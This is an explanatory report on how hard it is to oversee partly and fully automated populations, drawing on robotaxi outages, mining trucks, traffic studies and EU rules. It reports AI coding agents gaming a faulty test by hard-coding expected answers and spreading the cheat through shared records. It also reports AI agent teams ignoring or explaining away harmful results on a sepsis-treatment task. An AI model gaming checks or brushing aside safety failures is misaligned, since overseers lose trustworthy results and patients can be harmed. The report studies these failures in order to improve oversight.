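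The system was tested on a benchmark in which AI agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. An agent succeeds if it leaves the company's records in the correct state and tells the customer what they need to know. In all three versions of the shop test, the extra checks made the agent more reliable on requests with conflicts, but results across all requests were more mixed. In the main version, the system singled out only requests that contained a conflict, so it didn't waste checks on simple ones.

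AI can do the extra checking on difficult requests here, without a handover to a person. That could spare workers many takeovers like those Alibaba's workers handled. But the customers were simulated too, and the benchmark measures only whether the agent did the right thing. Real customers may lose patience with the added questions, as some did with Alibaba's agent, even when the agent eventually gets the order right.

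## Whether fully automated populations are easier to oversee

If oversight is hardest when a population is partially automated, it should become easier again once machines do everything. This is hard to test because no city has only driverless cars, and even Alibaba's AI agent had a worker behind it. The best evidence comes from robotaxi fleets on ordinary streets, groups of only AI agents, and theory. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) treats all-human and all-AI groups as the two ends of one scale, but few experiments have run the same task at both ends and in between.

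### The case for full automation

When every participant is a machine, there are no mixed encounters or handovers. Cars that run the same software also follow the same rules, so an overseer who knows how one car treats a dark traffic light knows how they all do. Corrections can reach every car at once, while changing the habits of thousands of human drivers takes much longer. In November 2026, California regulators barred Waymo's whole fleet from the state's freeways after a series of safety incidents, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026).

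Machines also keep better records than people do. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's logs recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. The city could identify only 42 incidents from phone calls and staff reports.

But complete logs help only people who have access to them. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes the hearing, where Waymo kept the number of stops confidential. Waymo disclosed the number three weeks later, but the city's transport agency still couldn't see where the cars had stopped or for how long.

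The argument that full automation would put all cars under a single rulebook also assumes a single operator. If five companies each ran a fifth of the cars and the cars met at random, 80% of encounters would be between cars from different companies. When human-driven and automated cars meet at random, encounters between the two kinds never exceed 50% of the total. Encounters between different companies' cars might be much safer than those between human-driven and automated cars, but an overseer would again have to know which cars follow which rules.

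### Collisions between identical cars

Even identical cars can collide. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robotic Uncertainty of Fully Autonomous Traffic*, model a lane that only automated cars use. Each car measures its surroundings with a small random error, plans its next move from that measurement, and carries out the plan with another small error. Occasionally the errors add up to a crash. For small risks, the chance of a collision on a kilometre of road is

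P = ρ × (H / τ) × c,

where ρ is the number of cars per kilometre, H is the period considered, τ is the length of one time step, and c is the chance that a given car collides in one step. With 20 cars per kilometre and ten steps a second, an hour contains 720,000 opportunities for a collision. To keep the hourly risk to one in a thousand, c has to be about 1.4 in a billion.

Shorter gaps between cars let more of them through but make collisions more likely, and a collision blocks the lane. Suppose longer gaps allow 2,000 cars an hour and the lane is blocked 1% of the time, while shorter gaps allow 2,400 and the lane is blocked 20% of the time. The average flow is then 1,980 cars an hour with the longer gaps and 1,920 with the shorter ones.

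The risk of a collision between two machines, r_MM, therefore depends partly on how closely an operator spaces its cars. A regulator could check that setting far more easily than the habits of human drivers. These collisions are also scattered, so a modest number of tow trucks and investigators could deal with them.

### The San Francisco power cut

A correlated failure is harder to deal with. Many machines fail at once because they share software, data or infrastructure.

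On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and the car waits for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks early on, out of caution, and that they had worked during smaller outages. They also caused no notable problems in the first hours of this outage. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed, so some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

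Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. More than 96% of the 1,593 long stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. SFCTA also wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that figure counts stops, and some cars stopped more than once.

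In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). The workers respond only when a car sends a request, rather than monitoring the cars continuously. This is efficient while requests are scattered, but it can fail suddenly when many arrive at once.

Suppose that 20 workers answer requests from 800 cars and each answer takes half a minute, so they can answer 40 requests a minute. If each car drives for half an hour between requests, about 26 requests arrive per minute and no car waits long. If a power cut shortens that interval to 10 minutes, 80 requests a minute arrive at first. Waiting cars don't send new requests, so the queue stops growing once half the cars are standing still. Each request then takes about 10 minutes, although the workers are as fast as before and no car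 has broken down.

The city did much of the extra work. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes 42 reported incidents with automated cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers, who already had about 40% more calls than usual, phoned Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times. They spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters.

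SFMTA acknowledges that it is hard to separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the power cut. Human drivers were stuck in traffic too, but each could decide alone when to cross a junction. A fleet of 829 human-driven taxis would have had a driver in each car to make that decision.

The cars also blocked each other. Stanford CIS points out that freeing one robotaxi may require moving another first, which is difficult if remote workers treat each car as a separate case.

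This failure only partly counts against full automation, because it occurred where a machine had to wait for a person. A car that never requested human help wouldn't have joined the queue. But it would have had to decide what to do at every dark junction by itself, and if it decided wrongly, the whole fleet would make the same mistake.

Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, which sends that information to the cars and reduces requests. According to SFCTA, the company has added a system for prioritizing problems and more training for hotline staff. Waymo was able to change the software across its fleet, as the case for full automation would predict, but it did so only after the old rule had failed fleet-wide.

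### Other fleet-wide stoppages

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan at about the same time. Some stopped on elevated roads, with passengers stuck inside for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*. Police blamed a system malfunction and reported no injuries. AP describes a passenger who was told on screen that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came and the passenger eventually got out alone. A few weeks later, China suspended new permits for automated driving nationwide.

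Caixin Global (2026) reported that the police began receiving calls from the public at 8:57 p.m. Even an authority with no access to the company's data can easily notice a stoppage this large, but getting to a hundred cars at once is difficult.

Fleets can also share a weakness that has little to do with driving software. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge in San Francisco's holiday traffic and blocked streets (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*).

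An operator that expects a hazard can take cars off the road before it arrives. Waymo tracked the storm that flooded San Francisco's streets on 18 November 2026 and reduced its fleet before pausing service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026). *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars still got stuck and caused traffic jams. Operators usually can't prepare this way for power cuts, because most aren't forecast.

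### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

Machines can also pick up failures from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which 20,111 AI agents worked on programming problems that contained a faulty test. Correct code failed this test, so an agent could pass only by cheating, for instance by writing the test's expected answer directly into the program. The instructions forbade cheating, and agents could report the faulty test instead.

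When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents could see a record of their teammates' work. When that record contained a cheat labelled as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. The effect varied by model. A single accepted cheat led to cheating rates between 58% and 96% in three OpenAI models, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test every time.

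Some agents cheated without having seen another agent cheat. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated.

Catching cheats did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the cheats remained in the record, and even the rejected ones showed other agents how to pass the test. Of the 172 agents who saw them, 59 cheated.

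Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and none of it was labelled as accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters among the rest rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, only 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds. On the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

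These groups contained no people, so the experiments can't show whether a mixed group would do better. People also break rules more readily after seeing others do it. But the results weaken one argument for full automation. A complete record of everyone's work helps an overseer find violations, but in these experiments violations also spread through that record. An overseer may need to hide work that breaks the rules from the other agents as well as reject it.

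### AI teams in which nobody takes responsibility

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers that all used the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

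The agents had to choose between safety and cost. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of the sepsis cases meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient.

Teams of agents put less weight on safety than single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, teams had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than single agents, or about 16 or 17 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on another task, so a model that does well on one task may not do well on the next.

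Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer kept to its own part of the job. Teams were less likely than lone agents to test the finished program on patient data, and agents in teams who noticed harmful results more often ignored them, explained them away or left them to someone else.

A group chat and peer review didn't reliably help. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system, and one programmer was made responsible for safety, with the authority to change any part of the code. The rule that aviation authorities adopted after Überlingen also settled in advance whose decision counts.

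This experiment didn't include people either, but it shows that overseers can't assess an all-AI group by testing its members one at a time. It also suggests that responsibility must still be assigned when a group has no people in it. A person could be the safety lead, but would then have to supervise eight fast programmers and face the problems Bainbridge described.

### A traffic warning that AI agents and people read differently

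*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) is the most direct test of whether fully automated populations are easier to oversee. It uses the same game with groups of people, groups of AI agents and mixed groups.

Every day, each player chooses one of two identical roads. If n of N players choose a road, the trip on that road takes 20 + 80n/N minutes. The trip takes 60 minutes for everyone if the players split evenly, and 100 if they all choose the same road.

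Players received a message naming the road that had been less crowded the day before. With this message alone, 50 AI agents averaged 64 minutes per trip. Ezaki and colleagues then added a warning that many drivers would see the message and switch to that road. The average rose to 95 minutes because nearly all the agents stayed on the crowded road, expecting the other to fill up, which it didn't. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, a single agent could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching, but hardly any did.

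The mixed groups had 20 players each and received the message with the warning.

| AI agents among 20 players | Average trip, whole group | People | AI agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 62 min | 62 min | – |
| 5 | 61 min | 61 min | 61 min |
| 10 | 62 min | 57 min | 67 min |
| 15 | 71 min | 44 min | 80 min |
| 20 | 96 min | – | 96 min |

Mixed groups of people and AI agents did about as well as people alone until half the players were AI agents. All-AI groups did worst, and replacing the last five people added 25 minutes to the average trip. People had kept delays down by learning to take the empty road. The group average does not show that they gained from this, while anyone who had sent an AI agent in their place would have lost out.

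The result depends on the model. Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini shifted in the same direction, but the warning slowed Haiku by only about 3 minutes and Gemini by about 5. The main model also did better when it could reason before choosing. But copies of a newer OpenAI model with its usual reasoning setting crowded onto one road even without the warning. Ezaki and colleagues ran the all-human, all-AI and mixed groups at different times, which makes the comparison less exact.

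An overseer could fix the problem by changing the message. When the researchers replaced it with plain travel times, the average fell from 92 minutes to between 67 and 74 within a few days. But on the first day, 96–100% of the agents switched to the other road, and the jam moved there with them. So a correction that reaches all machines at once can cause another correlated failure.

Giving AI agents different information also reduced crowding, without mixing in people. When Ezaki and colleagues gave the warning to only 5 of 20 AI agents and travel times to the rest, the average trip took 65 minutes, compared with 71 when nobody got the warning and 95 when everyone did.

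### Mixed groups that search better

*Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) also found that people improved the work of AI agents. Players tried to guess a hidden word and received a score for how close each guess was in meaning. Each game had ten rounds of ten guesses, and each new player saw the best guess so far. Either a person or Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played each round, and people didn't know that some guesses might come from an AI.

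Mixed groups scored highest, averaging 88, and AI-only groups scored lowest, averaging 65. All-human groups were in between but caught up with the mixed groups by the last rounds. Agents in AI-only groups kept guessing words close to the best one so far, and only 37% of the words in a game were distinct, compared with 58% in mixed groups. People's guesses led the AI agents away from dead ends. The AI agents did better in mixed groups than in AI-only groups, while people's scores hardly changed.

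Combining two AI models, Gemini and GPT-5.1, raised the score to 73. This increase was about a third of the gain from adding people, so part of the benefit comes from having different kinds of player. Both models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may search more widely.

In this task, partial automation gave the best results of the three, the opposite of what we would see if harm peaked at partial automation. This doesn't show that mixed groups are easier to oversee, because nobody measured the work of supervising them. Variety also helps in guessing words, whereas at a junction it helps if everyone follows the same rule.

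### Why detection and reserves decide the matter

Full automation tends to replace many small, varied failures with fewer shared ones. Suppose that each of 1,000 machines has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in any hour, so that one fails per hour on average, and that a team can handle five failures an hour. If the machines fail independently, the team is overwhelmed in about five hours a year, usually by just one failure more than it can handle. If they all fail together or not at all, the team is overwhelmed in about nine hours a year, each time with 995 failures more than it can handle, and it has no failures to practice on the rest of the year.

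The average failure rate is the same in both cases, so an overseer can't use it to decide how many people to keep in reserve. Robotaxis can have far fewer crashes than human drivers and still need a large emergency staff. Senator Edward Markey has asked the federal road-safety regulator to investigate the industry's remote assistance, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

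As automation spreads, there are also fewer people who can take over when machines fail. If machines handle a share p of the work and all fail at once, the remaining people face 1/(1 − p) times their usual load, which is double at 50% automation and ten times at 90%. At Klarna, where the AI assistant handles about two thirds of chats, an outage would leave human agents with about three times their usual number. This part of the burden keeps growing as automation increases, rather than peaking partway, until no people are left to take over.

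Detection matters most for failures that nobody can see from the street. Stalled cars are easy to notice, but when a whole fleet follows the same slightly unsafe rule, there are no outliers to investigate. In a mixed population, the overseer can compare the machines with people who behave differently. In the routing game, the short trips of the people on the empty road would have revealed the agents' mistake.

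A fully automated population can be easier to oversee than a mixed one, but only if the overseer can detect an error that every machine makes and has enough reserves to handle the largest failure the machines could share. Running different software on different machines would make such failures smaller, but the overseer would then have to deal with more than one set of rules.

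## Fast, slow or separated: ways to pace deployment

If a partly automated population can do worse than an all-human or a fully automated one, a government might try to get through the mixed stage quickly, avoid it, or keep people and machines apart. Changing Lanes proposed all three in its 2025 essay *The 50% Problem*, which argues that traffic automation is at its worst when between 45% and 55% of vehicles are automated.

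According to the essay, human habits still govern the road while fewer than 30% of cars are automated. Between 30% and 45%, there are too few human drivers to set the norms and too few automated cars to coordinate with each other. Conditions improve once automated cars make up 60–70% of traffic and set the norms themselves. The essay bases these thresholds on imagined scenes, such as two robotaxis and two human drivers arriving at a four-way stop together, and gives no measurements. It also counts driver-supervised cars as automated, along with robotaxis. Its 50% figure therefore combines problems in encounters between cars with problems in handovers between a car and its driver, and the two kinds of problem may peak at different shares of automated cars.

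### Rushing through the middle or stopping short of it

One of the essay's proposals is to choose limited zones and raise the automated share there from 30% to 70% within a few years. If cars meet at random, 42% of encounters are mixed at either end of that range and 50% at the midpoint. The city would be rushing through a range whose middle is only slightly worse than its ends.

Another proposal is to keep the automated share below 50% with permits, fees or restrictions. This could hold a population near its peak risk. In the first section's most dangerous example (r_HH = 10, r_HM = 20, r_MM = 2), average risk peaks at 13.6. A cap at 45% would hold it at 13.3, and a cap at 30% at 13.5. Keeping risk below 11 would require a cap of about 5%. If mixed encounters are safer than human ones, a cap prevents no harm and gives up the benefits of further automation.

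Under the same formula, if the automated share rises steadily from 0% to 100%, each of the three kinds of encounter makes up a third of the total over the whole transition. The average risk is therefore the mean of the three rates, which is 10.7 in this example, compared with 10 before automation. A 30-year transition would add as much harm as two years of all-human traffic causes, and full automation would make up for it within two and a half years. A 10-year transition would add a third as much. But if the share got stuck at 50%, the risk would stay at 13 indefinitely. Finishing the transition therefore matters more than its speed, at least while the three rates stay fixed.

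### Sweden's overnight switch

Sweden made the fastest change of traffic rules on record at this scale when it switched from driving on the left to driving on the right at 5 a.m. on Sunday, 3 September 1967. Baldwin, in *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*, describes more than four years of preparation. Workers put up or replaced about 220,000 signs and covered many of them until the day. They painted the new road markings white so that drivers could follow the old yellow ones until the switch. Most traffic stopped for five hours, and for up to 28 in Stockholm. The government lowered speed limits, and nearly 150,000 volunteers helped pedestrians at busy crossings.

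In the first two months after Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967, fatal accidents were far below the seasonal average, and total accidents were about average. Injuries to cyclists and moped riders were higher than usual in the first weeks. Popular Science gives 1,077 road deaths for 1967, down from 1,313 in 1965, but Swedes still drove on the left for two thirds of 1967. MoneyWeek's *Sweden switches to driving on right-hand side of the road* reports that insurance claims fell by 40% and returned to their old level after two years.

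The average driver slipped back into left-hand habits at least once, and about twice as many pedestrians as before looked the wrong way first. Lower speeds and extra caution probably kept these mistakes from killing more people.

Sweden could switch from driving on the left to driving on the right overnight because the same people in the same cars could follow either rule. Both rules were about equally safe if everyone followed them, but a mixture would have been disastrous, so a gradual change would have made no sense. In the encounter formula, r_HH and r_MM would be equal and r_HM enormous. With automation, most of the gain comes from replacing the cars, which takes years. If a country replaced 5% of its cars each year, always swapping human-driven cars for automated ones, going from 30% to 70% automated would take eight years.

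Even in Sweden, some equipment had to change gradually. Buses had doors on the left, and rebuilding or replacing the buses took many months, so about 1,650 had doors on both sides at the time of the switch. Because these buses worked under either rule, the fleet could change slowly even though the rule changed all at once.

The Swedish method is therefore better suited to changing the rules that automated cars follow than to replacing the cars. An operator that changes how its whole fleet treats dark traffic lights could lower the cars' speed for a few days and raise it again once the results are good. The Swedish government did much the same, raising its speed limits in steps according to the accident figures.

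Sweden's planners also decided against early practice, because in simulated driving, people who went from left-hand to right-hand traffic and back made more mistakes than people who had never switched. Temporary arrangements could carry a similar risk. Changing Lanes, for example, suggests reserving lanes for automated cars only at certain hours, which would require drivers to switch between two sets of rules every day.

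### Starting early with imperfect cars

*Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), from the American research institution RAND, makes the best-known argument for starting early. It presents work by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. In one of their scenarios, cars 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020. The cars become about 90% safer by 2035, cover 80% of all miles after 40 years, and save about 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In another scenario, regulators delay the cars until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People adopt them faster, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070, or about 26,000 fewer for each year of delay.

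In RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves examined 500 scenarios and found that waiting for much safer cars never led to fewer deaths in the long term. In the worst case, it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

RAND explains that the model calculates deaths from assumptions its users supply, such as when automated cars arrive and how the safety of other vehicles changes, so these figures aren't forecasts. Mozes (2017), in *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives*, quotes Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association, who called the analysis "deeply speculative" because there was no agreed way to measure the cars' safety. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of a self-driving company at the time.

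The safety of mixed traffic depends crucially on whether automated cars make other people's driving more dangerous. If a fifth of cars are automated and crash 10% less often than the rest, total crashes fall by 2%, and a 2.5% increase in ordinary cars' crashes would cancel the gain. If the automated cars crash 90% less often, ordinary cars' crashes would have to rise by 22.5% to cancel it. A regulator that waits for safer cars therefore gets a larger margin against side effects that are hard to measure in advance.

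The case for early deployment also depends on how cars improve. Groves thought nearly perfect cars might be extremely difficult to achieve without widespread deployment. But Waymo, which had only about 3,000 cars in February 2026, now reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. RAND's stricter policies required cars to be 75% or 90% safer. These figures are only loosely comparable, because RAND counted deaths nationwide and Waymo's cars drive only in selected cities. Still, a company can evidently make much safer cars without first selling millions of mediocre ones.

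However, a regulator can't require complete proof before any deployment. Kalra and Paddock estimated in *Driving to Safety* that automated cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. That would have taken the test fleets of the time tens or even hundreds of years. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are near the bottom of that range, and the company had to put its cars on public streets to drive them.

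That leaves limited deployment as the most informative test. It can reveal faults that crash rates don't show, as it did when a power cut in San Francisco overwhelmed Waymo's remote workers. A fleet ten times as large could have blocked many more streets. Limited deployment also reduces the risk of a backlash like the one in China, which suspended new permits after the stoppage in Wuhan. Kalra herself thought the right standard for deployment was probably somewhere between just better than average and nearly perfect.

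At RAND's average of 26,000 lives lost per year of delay, a three-month pause for testing would itself lead to about 6,500 deaths over the following decades. That figure is for delaying the whole national rollout, so pausing in one city would lead to far fewer.

### Lanes reserved for automated cars

Changing Lanes' remaining proposal is to separate automated cars from human drivers. *Network-wide safety impacts of dedicated lanes for connected and autonomous vehicles* (Sha, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a simulation of evening traffic in a suburban part of Manchester. Automated cars had to use a reserved lane on a motorway, on a main road (an A-road) or on both, unless their route made that impossible. The researchers counted conflicts and estimated statistically how many would become crashes. The table compares the estimated crash rate with the rate for the same mix of cars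 without a reserved lane.

| Automated share | Left lane, motorway and A-road | Left lane, motorway only | Right lane, A-road only | Left lane, A-road only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | +5% | +5% | +3% | −5% |
| 40% | +3% | +9% | −3% | −5% |
| 60% | −3% | +4% | −5% | −12% |
| 80% | +11% | +18% | −1% | −3% |

When 20% of cars were automated, three of the four arrangements made the roads slightly more dangerous. The location of the reserved lane mattered at least as much as the share of automated cars. Reserving the left lane of the A-road reduced crashes at every share tested, while reserving a lane only on the motorway increased them at every share. Sha and colleagues also report 53–58% fewer conflicts at an 80% share than in all-human traffic, but conflicts fell by a similar amount without a reserved lane, so most of the improvement came from the automated cars.

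Part of the problem with separating automated cars is road space. If a three-lane motorway reserves one lane when 20% of cars are automated, the other 80% have to share two lanes, so each of those lanes carries 40% of the traffic instead of 33%. When 80% of cars are automated, the reserved lane would have to carry 2.4 times its normal load. A reserved lane is easiest to justify when the automated share of traffic roughly matches the lane's share of the road.

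When only 20% of cars were automated, separation slightly increased conflicts between automated cars and human drivers, and conflicts between human drivers rose too. Sha and colleagues suggest this was because cars had to merge more often to reach other lanes or leave the road.

The size of these effects is uncertain. Each scenario had only ten runs, so a change of 3–5% may be noise. The researchers also set the threshold for a conflict at 1.5 seconds for human drivers but at 1.0 or 0.5 seconds for the two generations of automated cars, which favours automation. Other studies in their review reached different conclusions about the best share. After simulating toll lanes in Florida, Abdel-Aty's team recommended restricting connected cars to those lanes when their share was 10–30%. Those lanes already existed, so the restriction may have disadvantaged ordinary traffic less.

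Reserved lanes can also change how people drive next to them. Sha and colleagues describe a simulator experiment with 51 drivers in which people followed the car ahead more closely when they drove beside platoons in a reserved lane. In another experiment, with 34 drivers, people kept much shorter gaps when cars could enter and leave the reserved lane anywhere than when access was limited. Fewer entry points might therefore make drivers less likely to copy the platoons' close following, but would also concentrate merging in fewer places.

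Separation should benefit each automated car less as automation spreads. The car still has to enter and leave its lane, but the lane keeps it away from fewer human drivers. This is another reason not to keep reserved lanes permanently once most cars are automated. The manufacturer's incentives also matter, since Di and colleagues found that it chose cheaper sensors when its cars had their own lanes.

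### Where people approach driverless trucks

Mines should be better suited to separation than cities, because one company controls the roads, the vehicles and who may enter. Mines in Western Australia use driverless haul trucks, and WorkSafe Western Australia's *Safe Mobile Autonomous Mining in Western Australia* (2025) gives guidance on controlling them and identifying their risks. But people still have to enter the machines' area when something breaks.

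AMSJ's *Near miss following unplanned movement of autonomous haul trucks* describes two driverless trucks that lost contact and stopped, as intended, when a trailer providing wireless coverage failed. Two operators went to recover them by hand. As they prepared to board, the last vehicle without a connection was deactivated, which removed the "safety bubble" holding the trucks in place. Both trucks resumed their last command and drove forward.

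The automatic stop worked as designed, but the operators couldn't tell that a change elsewhere would start the trucks again. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) recommends that mines define the states in which people can approach a truck and make those states recognisable in the field. It also recommends robust communications and suggests that operators consider moving trucks by remote control. A separated system therefore still needs rules for handovers, and people may have had little practice with them because they rarely enter the separated area.

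Separation also does not prevent collisions between machines. Mining Magazine's *Autonomous trucks collide at Jimblebar* reports that two driverless trucks hit each other at a mine in Western Australia, apparently because of road conditions rather than a fault in the control system.

It is hard for outsiders to judge whether separation has made mines safer, or by how much. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Reportable incidents* names interactions between vehicles, equipment and pedestrians as leading factors in potentially serious incidents, but it covers all mines, including those without automation. According to the blog Failure First, Australia has no public database of incidents with autonomous mining vehicles.

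### Why firms may stop partway

Society can only get through the mixed period quickly if that period ends. Changing Lanes predicts "permanent hybridity" on the roads, because rural drivers, emergency services and car enthusiasts will keep driving. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) gives an economic reason to expect the same within firms. An AI system's accuracy improves with more data, computing power and model size, but each further gain requires a larger increase in these than the last. A firm may therefore do best to automate most of a task and pay people to do the rest.

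In simplified notation, the firm chooses how accurate an AI to use so as to minimise

W(1 − δr) + κ,

where W is what the task would cost with human labour alone, δ is the fraction of the work that AI could do in principle, r is the share of that fraction it actually takes over, and κ is the cost of the AI. A more accurate AI raises both r and κ. Li and colleagues estimate r from how much uncertainty the AI leaves for people to resolve. For instance, an AI might narrow a scan down to a few plausible findings, so that a radiologist has less to decide.

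Suppose a task costs $100,000 a year in labour and AI could in principle do all of it. In this example, an AI that does 80% of the work costs $5,000, and each halving of the remaining human work doubles the AI's cost.

| Work done by AI | Labour cost | AI cost | Total for one firm | Total per firm if ten share the AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 80% | $20,000 | $5,000 | $25,000 | $20,500 |
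| 90% | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $11,000 |
| 95% | $5,000 | $20,000 | $25,000 | $7,000 |
| 97.5% | $2,500 | $40,000 | $42,500 | $6,500 |
| 98.75% | $1,250 | $80,000 | $81,250 | $9,250 |

A single firm would stop at 90%, but if ten firms share the cost, the cheapest option is 97.5%. Li and colleagues found the same tendency when they applied the model to 420 tasks that involve computer vision. When each firm built its own system, the work worth automating accounted for about 11% of the pay for those tasks, and most of that automation was partial. The percentage rose sharply when many firms could share one system, and the systems they adopted then usually did most of the targeted work.

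The model holds wages, the price of computing and the set of tasks fixed. It also leaves out any benefit from AI that does better work than people. If AI becomes cheaper or proves much better than people, firms would have reason to automate beyond the point where they stop today. Klarna, for example, has kept people in customer service while giving its AI more work.

The model also includes the work that AI leaves for people, but not the additional time they spend supervising the AI, catching up after a handover or repairing errors that a supervisor missed. Counting that additional time would make partial automation less attractive. Demirer and colleagues, whose model includes the cost of checking, found that a firm may automate a step that a person does better just to avoid an extra check. Whether a firm stops at partial automation depends on whether the cost of better AI grows faster than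 the cost of supervising less accurate AI.

A firm that stops at 90% also has few people in reserve if the AI fails. The firm may not count the cost of such a failure if most of it falls on customers or emergency services, so the cheapest mixture for the firm could still be bad for everyone else.

### What the EU requires of overseers

If partially automated populations last, someone has to remain able to oversee them. The European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements for overseeing high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and override it or stop it in a safe state. The law also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Under the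 European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) starts them on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Most systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

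The Act reaches cars and industrial machines mainly through other laws. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 109 Amendment to Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* shows that EU motor-vehicle rules for AI safety components must take the high-risk requirements "into account". Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must add those requirements to the machinery law.

Article 14 suits a shared task, in which a person supervises a particular system. It suits a mixed population less well, because every car in a fleet could meet the standard while nobody has enough staff to handle a thousand requests at once. The duty to provide a safe stop is also harder to meet than it sounds. The mining trucks had stopped before they drove towards the operators, and a robotaxi that stops at a dark junction may be safe for its passenger but block an ambulance. Article 14 doesn't mention such problems, but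 regulators could use its requirement that oversight match the "context of use" to address them.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* makes the more basic objection that overseers keep their skill by doing the work, which the AI now does for them. A law can guarantee that someone is able to press the stop button, but not that they will know when to press it. This is Bainbridge's argument from 1983 applied to office work. The article cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors about 55% of the time even though they had the information to catch the system's mistake.

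Those studies support the concern about automation bias better than the one about lost skill. For lost skill, the article relies on hypothetical cases, such as a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years. It also claims that oversight risk rises with an AI's capability, which needn't be true if errors become rare enough. Its remedies are sensible either way. It recommends that overseers regularly practise the work without the system and demonstrate that they can override it.

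### Rules for expanding in steps

A regulator can set conditions for moving from one share of automation to the next, since none of this evidence identifies a share that is safe or dangerous everywhere. For this, it needs separate counts of harm for encounters between two people, between a person and a machine, and between two machines, and the frequency of each kind. It also needs these figures for different types of place, because Virdi and colleagues found that the same cars made some junctions safer and others more dangerous. Operators should also report crashes that their cars may have caused without touching anyone, which Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out.

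The early steps should be small because they add the most mixed encounters. If cars meet at random, raising the automated share from 0% to 10% raises the share of mixed encounters from 0% to 18%, while going from 40% to 50% raises it only from 48% to 50%. At high shares, the main concern becomes whether enough people remain to take over when machines fail. Going from 80% to 90% doubles the total load each remaining person would face if every machine failed, so a regulator should require evidence that the operator can cope with such a failure before allowing that step.

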